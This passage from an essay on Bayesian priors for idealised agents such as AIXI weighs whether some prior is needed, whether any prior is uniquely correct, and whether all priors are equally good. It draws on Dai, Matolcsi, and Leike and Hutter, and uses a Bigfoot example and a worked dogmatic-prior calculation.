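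The usual remedy is to stipulate that a reward has the same value in every world, as AIXI's definition does by making rewards numbers that count equally in every environment. Matolcsi suggests imagining a bet whose prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens, such as a happy planet appearing far away. This works well for bets on rain or hyperinflation, but badly for bets on whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it.

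One reader of Dai's essay objected that if priors are a matter of taste, people might as well choose one under which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people already care about other worlds, which keeps them from choosing such a prior just as it keeps them from giving everything infinite utility. Someone who learned that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't spend all their savings on lottery tickets. If they wouldn't, they already care more about the many worlds where the tickets lose than about the few where they win.

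This is a good answer for most people, but it describes the weights they have without showing that those weights are right. Someone who cared mainly about the winning worlds would buy the tickets, and the answer gives them no reason not to.

### Are some priors worse than others?

The arguments bear on the three claims in different ways.

| Argument | Some prior is needed | No prior is uniquely correct | All priors are equally good |
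|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and Hutter's verdict on AIXI | Doesn't address it | Supports it, since universality allows very different priors | Doesn't support it |
| Wyeth's defence | Supports it | Supports it | Leaves room for more and less natural machines |
| Howson's and Huttegger's view | Supports it | Supports it | Leaves it open |
| Gilboa and Samuelson's theorem | Supports it | Many rankings succeed in the long run | Counts against it, since some rankings fail |
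| The malign prior | Doesn't address it | Suggests that a natural machine wouldn't be enough | Counts against it |
| Priors as degrees of caring | Assumes it | Supports it | Makes it a question about values |

The case that some prior is needed is very strong. The case that no prior is uniquely correct is also strong but less complete, because there might be a correct prior that nobody has found. One reader of Leike and Hutter's paper believed in a true measure of complexity, perhaps an unknowable one, by which 16 would be simpler than 13 because it is 2^(2^2). These arguments don't refute that belief. But Müller's point about renaming makes it hard to see what would make such a measure true, and an unknowable prior wouldn't help anyone choose an action at step 201.

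It doesn't follow that all priors are equally good. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi is sympathetic to the view that probabilities are subjective, but he wouldn't treat the friend's estimate as a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate. He has looked into many rooms and never found Bigfoot. "Bigfoot is in the next room now" is a short program on some universal machines, so the friend may be coherent. Matolcsi can still think the friend is badly wrong and refuse to bet at the friend's odds.

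He is judging the friend by his own beliefs, which depend on his own prior. The designer of an agent is in the same position. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that going back to A leads to hell. An agent with an ordinary prior will go back to A, which the designer values at 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An agent with the dogmatic prior will stay with B, which is worth 0.1. The designer therefore has a good reason to reject the dogmatic prior, and would prefer it only if they thought the chance of hell was above 8/9.
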